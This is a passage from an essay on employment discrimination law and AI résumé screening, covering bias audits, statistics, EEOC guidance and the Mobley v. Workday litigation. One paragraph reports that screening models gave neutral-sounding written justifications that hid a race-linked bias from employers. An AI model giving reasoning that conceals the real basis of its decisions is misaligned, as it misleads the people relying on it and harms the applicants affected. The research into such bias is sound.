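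Researchers usually test these models the way economists test employers, by submitting the same résumé under different names. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. They varied the names on more than 550 real résumés, according to the University of Washington (2024). The models favoured names associated with white people 85 percent of the time and names associated with women 11 percent of the time, and never favoured a Black man's name over a white man's.

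Other early studies found advantages for women. Economists writing in VoxDev's *AI in hiring* had leading models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés. Women scored higher than men with the same qualifications, and Black men scored lower. Knowledge at Wharton describes an audit of 11 models in which women and racial minorities received slightly higher ratings than white men.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether the direction of the bias had changed over time. The researchers took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote pairs of applicant profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They asked 14 models whether to call each applicant, using 24,024 pairs per model. Only pairs in which the two applicants got different answers show an effect of the name. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo,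 released in 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, and the white applicant got the call in 953 of them. If names had made no difference, those pairs would have split about evenly.

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. Human employers had favoured them by 1.6 points in the field experiment whose design the study copied. But none of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white applicants, and nine favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men. Ten of the twelve later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

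Audits with such simple prompts may understate the gaps. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed that several leading models showed little bias when the prompt was short and told them not to discriminate. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over white and female over male candidates.

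They also removed the names and added an alumni group from either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models' decisions still changed. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they gave neutral-sounding justifications, so an employer reading them would not have noticed the bias.

A model can also favour women on one question and men on another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate a salary for twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by between 1 and 2.8 percent, whether it played an ordinary recruiter or a senior one. Some of the gap came from wording, because the researchers had also described the men with adjectives like "decisive" and the women with adjectives like "empathetic". When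 both versions had the same adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior one. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were tested in both this study and Gao's, and in Gao's they approved more women than men for a call.

The wording of an employer's job advertisement can also matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six models whose weights anyone can download. Advertisements written in assertive, stereotypically masculine language lowered the scores the models gave to women, and language that hinted at exclusion lowered the scores of non-white candidates. An employer could therefore create a disparity by editing an advertisement, without changing the software.

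These results are hard to combine because the models, questions and résumés all differ. They do suggest that an employer can't rely on an audit of another model, or of an earlier version of its own model, and that a model may disadvantage either minority applicants or white men, both of whom Title VII protects.

Name-swapping audits also measure something narrower than disparate impact. If changing only the name changes the result, the software is treating otherwise identical people differently, which is close to disparate treatment, although it may be hard to show that anyone intended it. Disparate impact concerns the results for real applicants, whose résumés differ in many ways. A ranker that ignores names could still exclude most women by penalising career gaps, and a name-swapping audit would miss it.

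### A gap that no single employer can see

Employers that use a screening tool may be unable to see even a consistent gap in its selection rates. Suppose 200 employers use the same tool, each has 50 male and 50 female applicants, and the tool selects 50 percent of the men and 45 percent of the women. We can use the formula for z given earlier to compare what each employer would see with what someone with all the records would see.

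| | One employer, on average | All 200 employers |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 25 of 50 | 5,000 of 10,000 |
| Women selected | 22.5 of 50 | 4,500 of 10,000 |
| Impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Standard error | √(0.475 × 0.525 × 0.04) = 0.0999 | √(0.475 × 0.525 × 0.0002) = 0.00706 |
| z | 0.05 / 0.0999 = 0.5 | 0.05 / 0.00706 = 7.1 |

If the national retailer's figures from the earlier example were spread over 200 employers using the same tool, the tool would reject two or three more women at a typical employer than it would at the men's rate. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, and z would be far below the 1.96 that most courts look for. Across all 200 employers, the gap would be 500 women, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

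Actual results would vary from employer to employer. If the tool's underlying selection rates are 50 percent for men and 45 percent for women, roughly 14 of the 200 employers would see a significant gap against women by chance, and one or two would see a significant gap against men. About a quarter would see an impact ratio for women below four-fifths. An employer in any of these groups could not tell whether the cause was the tool or an unusual set of applicants.

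Only the vendor holds the pooled data, and it has little reason to analyse them, because a plaintiff could later demand the analysis in court. A rejected applicant can't get the records without suing, and has little reason to sue over a shortfall of two or three women. The EEOC could use a commissioner's charge and subpoenas to collect results from many employers, but it has given up disparate-impact investigations.

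Agencies may also be unable to rely on results pooled across employers, because the Uniform Guidelines let them use other employers' results only if those employers used the procedure in the same way and in similar circumstances. An employer could argue that it set a different pass mark or hired for a different job. In *Mobley v. Workday*, rejected applicants are suing a vendor instead of an employer, and the case may show whether courts will consider a tool's results across employers.

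### What real hiring data show

One vendor, pymetrics, let outside researchers analyse its records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, 2026). Applicants played online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then either recommended an applicant or didn't, and an employer with thousands of applicants was unlikely to consider those it didn't recommend.

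Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Pymetrics had earlier reported similar combined figures as a sign that its models were fair. The researchers then calculated the ratio separately for each position. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 had a ratio below four-fifths and a statistically significant gap. Running that many tests would produce some significant gaps by chance, and after a correction for this, about 82 positions remained, or 10.6 percent of the 772. More than a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

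Pooling hid the gaps here, but it revealed one in the example of 200 employers because that example assumes one tool with the same effect everywhere. Pymetrics built many models, and a gap at one position can offset an opposite gap at another. If software recommended only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses, the totals could look equal. A careful audit therefore has to pool results where employers use the same model for similar jobs and separate them where the models differ. The researchers found 42 models that more than one employer used.

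The researchers' count is probably low. About 60 percent of applicants had no race on record, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers also counted a position only if it failed both the four-fifths rule and the significance test, although most courts require only a significant difference. But a gap at this first step isn't by itself a violation, and the researchers could not tell whether the games predicted good work or whether a fairer model was available. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

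The records also show that the models repeatedly rejected the same people. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so a second employer using its models often made the same decision as the first. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4 percent every time, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to reduce the risk of rejection everywhere below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. However arbitrary the rejections are, disparate-impact law gives these people no claim unless the models reject their protected group more often.

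Software can also change which applicants advance. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran two randomised experiments with micro1, a recruitment platform with which two of the four authors are affiliated. The platform's AI interviewer questions applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and writes a report. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the interview, and only some of the recruiters who chose finalists saw the reports. Hiring managers, who didn't know which recruiters had picked whom, passed 46 percent of the finalists whose recruiters had seen a report and 29 percent of the others. This is evidence that such a tool can help, though passing an interview doesn't guarantee doing the job well.

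But about three quarters of the people invited to the AI interview never completed it. In this study, sex and the other recorded characteristics explained very little of who dropped out. Aka and colleagues cite another experiment, with about 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs, in which requiring an AI-scored interview cut the share who continued by about half and deterred women more than men. A pass rate calculated only from completed interviews would leave out the women who were deterred. Under the agencies' 1979 questions and answers on the Uniform Guidelines, someone who withdraws voluntarily is no longer an applicant, but an employer may have to justify a requirement that discourages one group more than others.

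### Naming the practice

A plaintiff challenging a résumé ranker must identify a particular practice, which could be the software as a whole, the cutoff of 500 résumés, the choice to predict length of service, or the weight given to a career gap. The plaintiff's best answer is that the ranker is one practice, just as an exam with 100 questions is one exam. If a judge asked which input caused the disparity, the exception for processes whose elements can't be separated should help, because a model combines its inputs into one score.

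Proving what the employer did with the score is harder. Some pymetrics customers saw a simple recommendation, and others saw applicants sorted into three or five bands. A recruiter may follow the score, glance at it or ignore it, and a rejected applicant can't tell which. The employer can say that its recruiters made the decisions. *Watson* lets a plaintiff challenge recruiters' judgement too, but if the company recorded the parts of the process separately, she still has to show which part caused the gap.

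Some hiring tools summarise résumés instead of passing or failing applicants. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four language models write nearly a million summaries of résumés that were identical except for the name. The facts in the summaries hardly changed, but the wording of the evaluations sometimes did, and this could change the decision of another model that read the summary. The changes didn't consistently favour any group, so a comparison of pass rates by group could show no disparity even though individual applicants were gaining or losing because of their names.

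### Validation by correlation

Criterion-related validation requires a correlation between scores and job performance. Machine learning finds correlations, so a vendor can nearly always produce one. Barocas and Selbst concluded that Title VII would excuse many discriminatory models, because courts accept practices that predict outcomes at work.

The usual significance test does little to weed out weak models. In a study of n workers, a correlation between a model's scores and job performance passes if it is at least about 1.96 / √n, a size that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty. That threshold is about 0.2 with 100 workers and 0.02 with 10,000. A vendor with records of 10,000 workers could therefore pass the test with a model that accounts for only 0.04 percent of the variation in performance (the square of 0.02) and ranks workers barely better than drawing lots.

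A judge doesn't have to accept this as proof. The correlation has to be with job performance, and a record of whom managers liked may not qualify. In *Albemarle* the Supreme Court rejected a study based on supervisors' vague rankings. The pymetrics models are open to a similar objection, since resembling current employees isn't the same as working well. Under the Third Circuit's standard, the parcel company would have to show that applicants outside the top 500 lacked the minimum qualifications for a dispatcher. That would be hard if it chose 500 because that was how many résumés its recruiters had time to read. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, a correlation of 0.02 might be enough.

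Burrows, the former EEOC chair, argues that the threat of liability gives employers one of their few legal reasons to check that screening software predicts job performance. This is a good argument for disparate impact law even for people who care little about disparities, because an employer that never checks may be paying for software that doesn't work.

### Less discriminatory algorithms

The third step of a disparate-impact case ought to be easier with software than with a strength test. A vendor can train the same ranker many times with slightly different settings or inputs, and the versions will often be about equally accurate but select different people. Suppose 20 versions of the dispatcher ranker predict good performance about equally well, but their impact ratios for women range from 0.75 to 0.95. The company could use the version with the 0.95 ratio and still predict performance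 about as well.

In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and colleagues argue that less discriminatory alternatives almost always exist, so it makes little sense to call a model necessary when an equally accurate one excludes fewer people. They propose that employers should have to make a reasonable search before using a model, and to prove in their defence that they did. This is sensible policy, because only the employer and its vendor can search easily. But Title VII makes the plaintiff prove that an alternative exists, and a court would have to stretch the meaning of business necessity to shift that burden to the employer. The Eighth Circuit did something like this in the Dial case when it made the company show that its other safety measures couldn't have produced the same results.

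Without that change, a rejected applicant has to find the better model herself. She would need an expert to build alternatives and the training data, which belong to the vendor or the employer. If she finds a better model, the employer may reply that it can't alter a product it only rents. The two sides can also argue about whether the models are equal. A version that looks fairer on last year's applicants may not be fairer on next year's, so *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) favours a standard of reasonableness over a purely numerical definition.

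### The ban on adjusting scores

The 1991 Act prohibits the simplest fix, which is to adjust scores or cutoffs by race or sex. The ban, in 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), covers employment-related tests and also forbids altering their results by race or sex in any other way. Congress was responding to a 1980s practice in which the US Employment Service reported each applicant's aptitude test score as a rank within their own racial group.

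So the parcel company can't give the model that ranks dispatcher applicants each person's sex and let it add five points to women's scores. The statute doesn't define "employment related tests", so a vendor might argue that a résumé score isn't one. That argument would do little to help the employer, because choosing people by sex is disparate treatment anyway.

Changes that apply the same rule to every applicant are easier to defend. The company can stop the ranker from using career gaps, or switch to predicting routing errors. Cofone, a law professor, proposes changing the training data, for example by correcting past decisions that reflect prejudice, so that the model never learns the bias and scores everyone in the same way. Similarly, Karvonen and Marks located the internal signal for race or sex in the models they tested and set it to a neutral midpoint for every résumé, which cut the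 gaps to below 2.5 percentage points.

Because of *Ricci*, the company should compare its 20 versions on old data before it scores this year's applicants. The Office of Legal Counsel would be suspicious of even that comparison if its purpose was to change the racial balance. If courts came to agree, a vendor could face claims whether it ignored a disparity or removed it.

### Auditing software and the four-fifths rule

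Many free software toolkits that check for disparate impact repeat the mistake of treating the four-fifths rule as the whole law. In 2022, Watkins and Chen, with Michael McKenna, showed how computer scientists came to make this mistake. A widely used definition in computer science left out the Guidelines' references to the agencies and to "evidence," so it treated any ratio below 0.8 as disparate impact. It also left out the limit to employment and compared each group with the majority group instead of the group with the highest rate.

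Dividing the smaller group's selection rate by the larger group's, instead of the lower rate by the higher, can reverse the result. Suppose 300 men and 100 women apply, and a tool passes 45 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women. Under the original rule, the men's ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, which is evidence of adverse impact on men. Under the changed rule, the ratio is 60/45, or 1.33, and the software reports no problem.

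People had downloaded the toolkits more than 600,000 times by February 2022. One of them, Aequitas, also applied the 0.8 threshold to other statistics, such as the rate of mistaken positive predictions. Pymetrics, which published audit-AI, described a ratio above 0.8 as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces. Microsoft's Fairlearn was an exception and suggested no threshold. The misreading persists in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), which calls the four-fifths rule the dominant legal test for adverse impact.

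The tool that the 200 employers share would pass a check by this kind of toolkit because its ratio is 0.90, even though the pooled gap is 7.1 standard deviations. Some toolkits also offer a function that alters the data until a failing ratio rises above 0.8. An employer that used it to change applicants' scores by race or sex could violate the ban on such adjustments.

### iTutorGroup and the EEOC's guidance on algorithms

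The EEOC's first settlement over hiring software concerned intentional discrimination. In 2022 it sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, for programming its application system to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to HR Dive, the software rejected more than 200 people this way. One applicant noticed because the system rejected her immediately, but the company offered her an interview when she reapplied about a day later, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one.

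In August 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000, an average of less than $1,825 for each rejected applicant, while denying the allegations. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) calls the case the agency's first suit over AI discrimination in hiring, but the software only had to compare a date of birth with a cutoff someone had typed in. The agency needed no statistics, validation study or access to a model. If the company had instead used a ranker that scored older people lower because of the dates on their degrees, the applicant's experiment would have proved much less. She also might not have been able to sue, since two appeals courts don't let outside applicants bring disparate-impact claims over age.

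The EEOC dealt with disparate impact from software mainly through advice. It started an initiative on algorithmic fairness in October 2021, published guidance on software that screens out disabled people in May 2022, and published a second document explaining how Title VII applies to algorithms in May 2023. According to the law blog Byte Back, the 2023 guidance warned employers that they could be responsible for a tool even if another company had designed or run it, and encouraged them to keep checking its results. It also described the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb, and suggested that an employer could be liable for not adopting a less discriminatory algorithm that the tool's developers had considered.

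None of this was binding, but it answered the question employers most often face when buying such a tool, whether they can rely on the vendor's assurances. The guidance did little to help find disparities, because it called for each employer to test its own results, and the 200 employers in the example could all have done so carefully and found nothing.

The agency took both documents off its website in January 2025, after Andrea Lucas became acting chair. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) attributes the removal to President Trump's orders reversing the previous administration's AI policy. His order on disparate impact came three months later. Pauline Kim, a law professor, told TechTarget that the guidance had only explained existing doctrine and that removing it didn't change the law. An employer-side lawyer told Law360 that companies should still build their own safeguards. By 2026,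 the National Law Review reported, the agency's one surviving page on AI and disability contained a YouTube video and links that no longer worked.

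## Can private lawsuits replace federal enforcement?

Because the EEOC answers nearly every disparate-impact charge with a right-to-sue notice, these claims now mostly depend on rejected applicants suing on their own. An applicant can bring the claim the agency would have brought, and the president cannot order her to drop it. But she has only 90 days to find a lawyer and file, and she starts without the evidence an EEOC investigation could have collected.

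### What a private plaintiff lacks

The EEOC can subpoena an employer's hiring records before it decides whether to sue. A private plaintiff usually gets them only after filing a complaint with enough facts to make a disparity plausible, but an applicant like the woman who failed the parcel company's crate test may know only her own result.

A private plaintiff also has no statisticians on staff, so her lawyers have to pay for an expert up front and recover the cost only if she wins. A bill of about half a million dollars, like Peoplemark's, is a lot to risk when the only money at stake is back pay.

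Applicants can share the cost of a lawsuit by suing as a class, but they need a judge's approval to do so, and the EEOC doesn't. The Supreme Court held in *General Telephone Company of the Northwest v. EEOC* (1980) that the agency doesn't have to satisfy the rules for class actions because it sues in its own name and for the public, even when it also seeks money for individuals. In that case, four employees had filed charges, and the EEOC sued over sex discrimination across the company's operations in four states.

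Private plaintiffs who sue as a class must satisfy Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The class must be too large for every member to join the suit by name, and its members must share a common question. The named plaintiffs must have claims typical of the class, and they and their lawyers must be able to represent everyone in it adequately. If the class seeks money, the common questions usually have to outweigh the individual ones.

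In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women because local managers had each made pay and promotion decisions in their own way. By contrast, the Court said, a biased test given to all applicants would raise a question common to the whole class. A hiring algorithm should therefore suit a class action better than managers' judgement does, if it works in much the same way for everyone.

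Many workers can't join a class because they have agreed to arbitration. Employers sometimes put the agreement in the application form, as the retailer Circuit City did in a case the Court decided in 2001. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the Court upheld agreements that require workers to arbitrate their claims individually. *The Growing Use of Mandatory Arbitration* (Colvin 2018) estimated from a survey of employers that 56 percent of non-union private-sector workers had to arbitrate disputes and that 23 percent had also given up class actions.

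Arbitration agreements between workers and employers don't bind the EEOC. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court let the agency seek money for a worker who had signed one. When the EEOC withdraws, there may be nobody left who can take an employer that uses these agreements to court over a practice that affects thousands of people. A software vendor is in a weaker position to rely on them because applicants usually make them with the employer.

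An applicant must also know that there is something to challenge. When an employer rejects her, federal discrimination law doesn't require it to tell her that software scored her, what the score was or which company made the software.

### How often private plaintiffs win

In *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (2006), law professor Michael Selmi found that plaintiffs in his sample won about 25 percent of disparate-impact claims in federal trial courts and about 19 percent on appeal. He concluded that the doctrine had worked mainly against written tests and had achieved little elsewhere. Stacy Seicshnaydre's *Is Disparate Impact Having Any Impact?* (2013) covered housing instead of employment and found a similar rate, with plaintiffs winning about a fifth of 92 appeals.

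Win rates like these leave out settlements, and employers with weak defences have the most reason to settle. Nielsen, Nelson and Lancaster (2010) tracked the outcomes of a sample of federal employment discrimination suits filed between 1988 and 2003. More than half settled, and plaintiffs won at trial in about 2 percent. Only a few percent of the suits included a disparate impact claim. Low win rates therefore don't prove that the claims are bad, but a lawyer deciding whether to spend half a million dollars on experts will take them into account.

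Private plaintiffs have won some large cases. Black applicants sued Chicago in 1998 over the cutoff on a firefighters' exam, and the city eventually had to hire 111 of them and pay thousands of others. Black and Latino teachers sued in 1996 over certification exams that kept them out of jobs in New York City's schools, and estimates of the city's bill have reached $1.8 billion. Each case lasted well over a decade. In both, everyone took the same exam and a public body had kept the scores, so it was much easier than it is with hiring software to show that the practice disproportionately excluded a group, which is the first step in a disparate impact case.

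### Mobley's claims against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in San Francisco, is the main attempt to bring a private group suit over hiring software. Workday sells a platform that employers use to receive and process job applications. Two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies use its products, according to BIN's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

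Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He filed a charge with the EEOC in June 2021, the agency dismissed it in November 2022, and he sued in February 2023, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). He sued Workday rather than any of the employers that had turned him down.

Mobley alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and has been rejected for all of them. His allegations appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). One job was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing contract work that matched the job's requirements. The insurer Unum rejected him at 1:50 one morning, 55 minutes after he applied. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse,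 a historically Black college, so software could infer his race and approximate age. Some employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and he alleges that people with depression do worse on these.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint against Workday in January 2024 but let him file another. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he had not shown that the discrimination statutes covered Workday or adequately identified a practice that caused a disparity.

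### The vendor as the employers' agent

The statutes cover employers, employment agencies and unions, and Workday says it is only a software vendor. In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley, its first on AI bias, according to Bloomberg Law. The *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024) argues that the law could cover Workday as an employment agency, as an indirect employer that controls access to other companies' jobs, or as the employers' agent. It takes no position on whether Mobley's allegations are true.

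In July 2024 Lin accepted the agent theory. The federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and appeals courts elsewhere had held outside firms liable when employers delegated traditional functions to them. One held a pension administrator liable in 1982 for a benefits formula that paid men more than women. Rejecting applicants is a traditional function of an employer, and Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading résumés.

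Lin tested the argument against agent liability with a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer that didn't know about the screening could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without agent liability, nobody would be liable. The example is about intent, but the vendor also matters in a disparate-impact case because it may be the only party that knows how the tool works.

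Lin also wrote that if an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker isn't its agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. Similarly, an email provider isn't liable for delivering rejections. Lin treated Workday differently because Mobley alleged, but has not yet proved, that its tools recommend some candidates and reject others instead of mechanically applying each employer's criteria.

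The judge rejected the employment agency theory because an agency finds workers for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She did not reach the indirect employer theory. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, since knowing that a tool disadvantages a group is not the same as intending it. Mobley can revive those claims if he finds evidence of intent.

The weakest part of the ruling is how it handles the disparity. Lin compared Mobley's 100 rejections to one employer rejecting 100 qualified applicants like him. But those applicants would have different résumés, while Mobley sent his own each time, so anything employers legitimately disliked about it would have counted against him everywhere. The plaintiffs later cited testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers,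 or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. At that rate, someone would be rejected 100 times in a row about once in 2,600 attempts. With so many applicants, this must happen to some people without discrimination. Mobley's record was enough for a first complaint, where a judge has to assume the facts are true, but it would not be enough at trial.

### The age collective

Mobley then asked to add other applicants to his age claim. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act borrows its procedure from the federal wage statute, which lets "similarly situated" people join a single case called a collective action. They have to opt in, unlike members of a class action, who are included unless they leave. The judge first decides on limited evidence whether to notify potential members, and the defendant can ask her to break up the group once there is more evidence.

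Lin approved the first stage in May 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and were denied "employment recommendations". An applicant was denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result wasn't a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the application automatically.

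Workday replied that it doesn't recommend anyone, and that the group therefore had no members. Lin pointed to a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. She said someone rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, but left open whether a "fair" rating would count too.

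Workday also argued that applicants differed too much in their qualifications. Lin answered that applicants can ask a court to stop a discriminatory practice without showing that they would have got the job, because the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Qualifications could matter later, when the court considers monetary relief for each person. Workday objected to the group's size too. It said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period and that a notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

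In July 2025 she added people scored by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, and in December she approved a plan for notifying members.

### The limits of private lawyers

The plaintiffs' lawyers nearly missed their chance to represent a class. Their request for class certification was due on January 16, 2026, and a week earlier they asked for six more months. In *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Lin wrote that Workday's evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". They had received a list of Workday's customers the previous October but had not subpoenaed any outside company, and they appeared to have left whole batches of Workday's documents unread for months. Lin questioned whether they could represent potentially hundreds of millions of people, but she lifted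 the deadline because some delay was reasonable.

EEOC lawyers could have made similar mistakes, as the agency's defeats in the Kaplan and Freeman cases show. But the EEOC can return to a problem with another case, whereas a poorly run class action can end the claims of everyone in it. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing says that more firms have joined the plaintiffs' side, and she suspects that Workday is trying to narrow the case so that it can settle.

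In June 2026 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The plaintiffs therefore can't check Workday's public claim that its tests confirm its tools don't harm protected groups. The EEOC would probably have faced the same privilege. To check the claim, the plaintiffs or the EEOC would have to obtain the applicants' records and do their own analysis.

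### The rulings of 2026

In November 2025 Mobley asked to add three plaintiffs, claims of sex discrimination, and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday responded by challenging the age claim, arguing that the age statute lets employees, but not applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two appeals courts had agreed with that reading, but neither covers California.

Lin rejected Workday's argument in March 2026. According to HR Dive, she followed a 2017 decision by another judge of her court and was persuaded by the EEOC's long-standing view that the statute covers applicants. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. A private plaintiff thus benefited from the EEOC's interpretation of the law, even though the agency no longer enforces it this way.

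In the March ruling, Lin also dismissed the California claims and the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma, but let the plaintiffs rewrite them. On June 22 she refused to dismiss the new versions (Maatman, Brown and Underwood 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, so Lin held that applicants outside California could sue under California law. She also held that Workday can be held directly liable under that law for its own conduct, even if no customer broke it. This matters for other vendors because many are based in California.

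The new disability claim is that the software can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave or employment gaps that fit a course of treatment. Lin allowed it to proceed. She struck an Asian American plaintiff's race claim and a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add them.

### Workday's argument against a group suit

The plaintiffs asked Lin on September 14, 2026, to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The news site Bot Mutiny reported both filings in *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026).

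Workday mainly argues that the classes don't share a single practice. The plaintiffs challenge Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight (which measures how well an application fits a vacancy) and Fetch (which finds past applicants for recruiters). Workday says that two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software. Recruiters at each one choose whom to reject, so in Workday's view a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

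The pymetrics study supports part of this argument, since combining the results of three different products could hide gaps, as combining many models did in that study. But where several employers share one model, the combined figures are the best available evidence. Workday's objection is therefore stronger against a single class covering all three features than against a class of people whom the same feature scored in the same way.

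Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 applicants. Their statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the AI features and at nearly 500 that had not. If so, the rejections alone are weak evidence of the software's effect. The plaintiffs can answer that Workday holds the records. It acknowledged in 2025 that it can see which customers use the AI features and, with a customer's consent, an applicant's Candidate Skills Match rating. Those records help the plaintiffs only if they have obtained them and matched them to individual applicants.

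Workday's most serious argument is that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained none, and gave no opinion on what caused any disparity. The judge suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age. If the plaintiffs still have no age analysis when they must prove their case, they cannot show a disparate impact, which is the first step, even if it is fair to let 15,000 people sue together.

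These descriptions of the evidence come from one side. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, nearly six years after Mobley filed his charge. No court has yet decided whether any Workday feature disadvantages anyone.

### Why the age claim stands apart

The constitutional argument against disparate impact is about race, and the Office of Legal Counsel did not include age in it. If the Supreme Court limited Title VII as the office proposes, Mobley's race claim would be much harder to win, and the sex claims probably would be too, but the age claim could continue.

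The age claim would fail for every applicant in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, if that court sided with the two appeals courts that exclude applicants from such claims. Workday also has the easier defence of a reasonable factor other than age. Matching a résumé to the skills in an advertisement seems to be such a factor, and the plaintiffs would have to explain why it isn't. The disability claims, like the age claim, are outside the constitutional dispute, but they are hard to try as a group.

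### What a ruling would mean for other vendors

If Lin certifies a class, a single trial could decide whether a screening feature has a disparate impact at hundreds of employers, using pooled records that no single employer can see. Other vendors would have to expect similar trials, and many would probably settle or test their products more carefully. Workday could ask the Ninth Circuit to review the class ruling immediately under Rule 23.

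If she refuses because customers configure the software, vendors will have a reason to offer more settings and leave the final step to a recruiter. Each applicant could still sue alone, but few would, because an expert costs far more than the back pay from one lost job. Lawyers might turn to large employers that use one tool with the same settings for thousands of similar jobs, since most of Workday's objections wouldn't apply to those cases.

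She could also certify a narrower group, such as applicants whom Candidate Skills Match rated "low" at employers that had enabled it. Vendors would then face the most legal risk from features that work the same way for every customer.

None of these rulings would settle whether a vendor is an agent. Lin's 2024 decision doesn't bind other judges, and it rests on allegations that Workday disputes. If the evidence shows that recruiters ignore the ratings, she could still find that Workday made no hiring decisions. If an appeals court upheld the agent theory after a trial, vendors in its region would have to justify their scores to applicants as employers do, including by proving that the scores relate to the job.

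### Suits over other hiring tools

In August 2025 Arshon Harper, a Black applicant representing himself, sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in Michigan over its use of screening software from the vendor iCIMS. He alleges that the company turned him down for about 150 jobs. Suing the employer avoids the question of whether the vendor is legally the employer's agent, and a single employer's settings are easier to examine. But Harper has to prove a disparity using only that employer's applicants.

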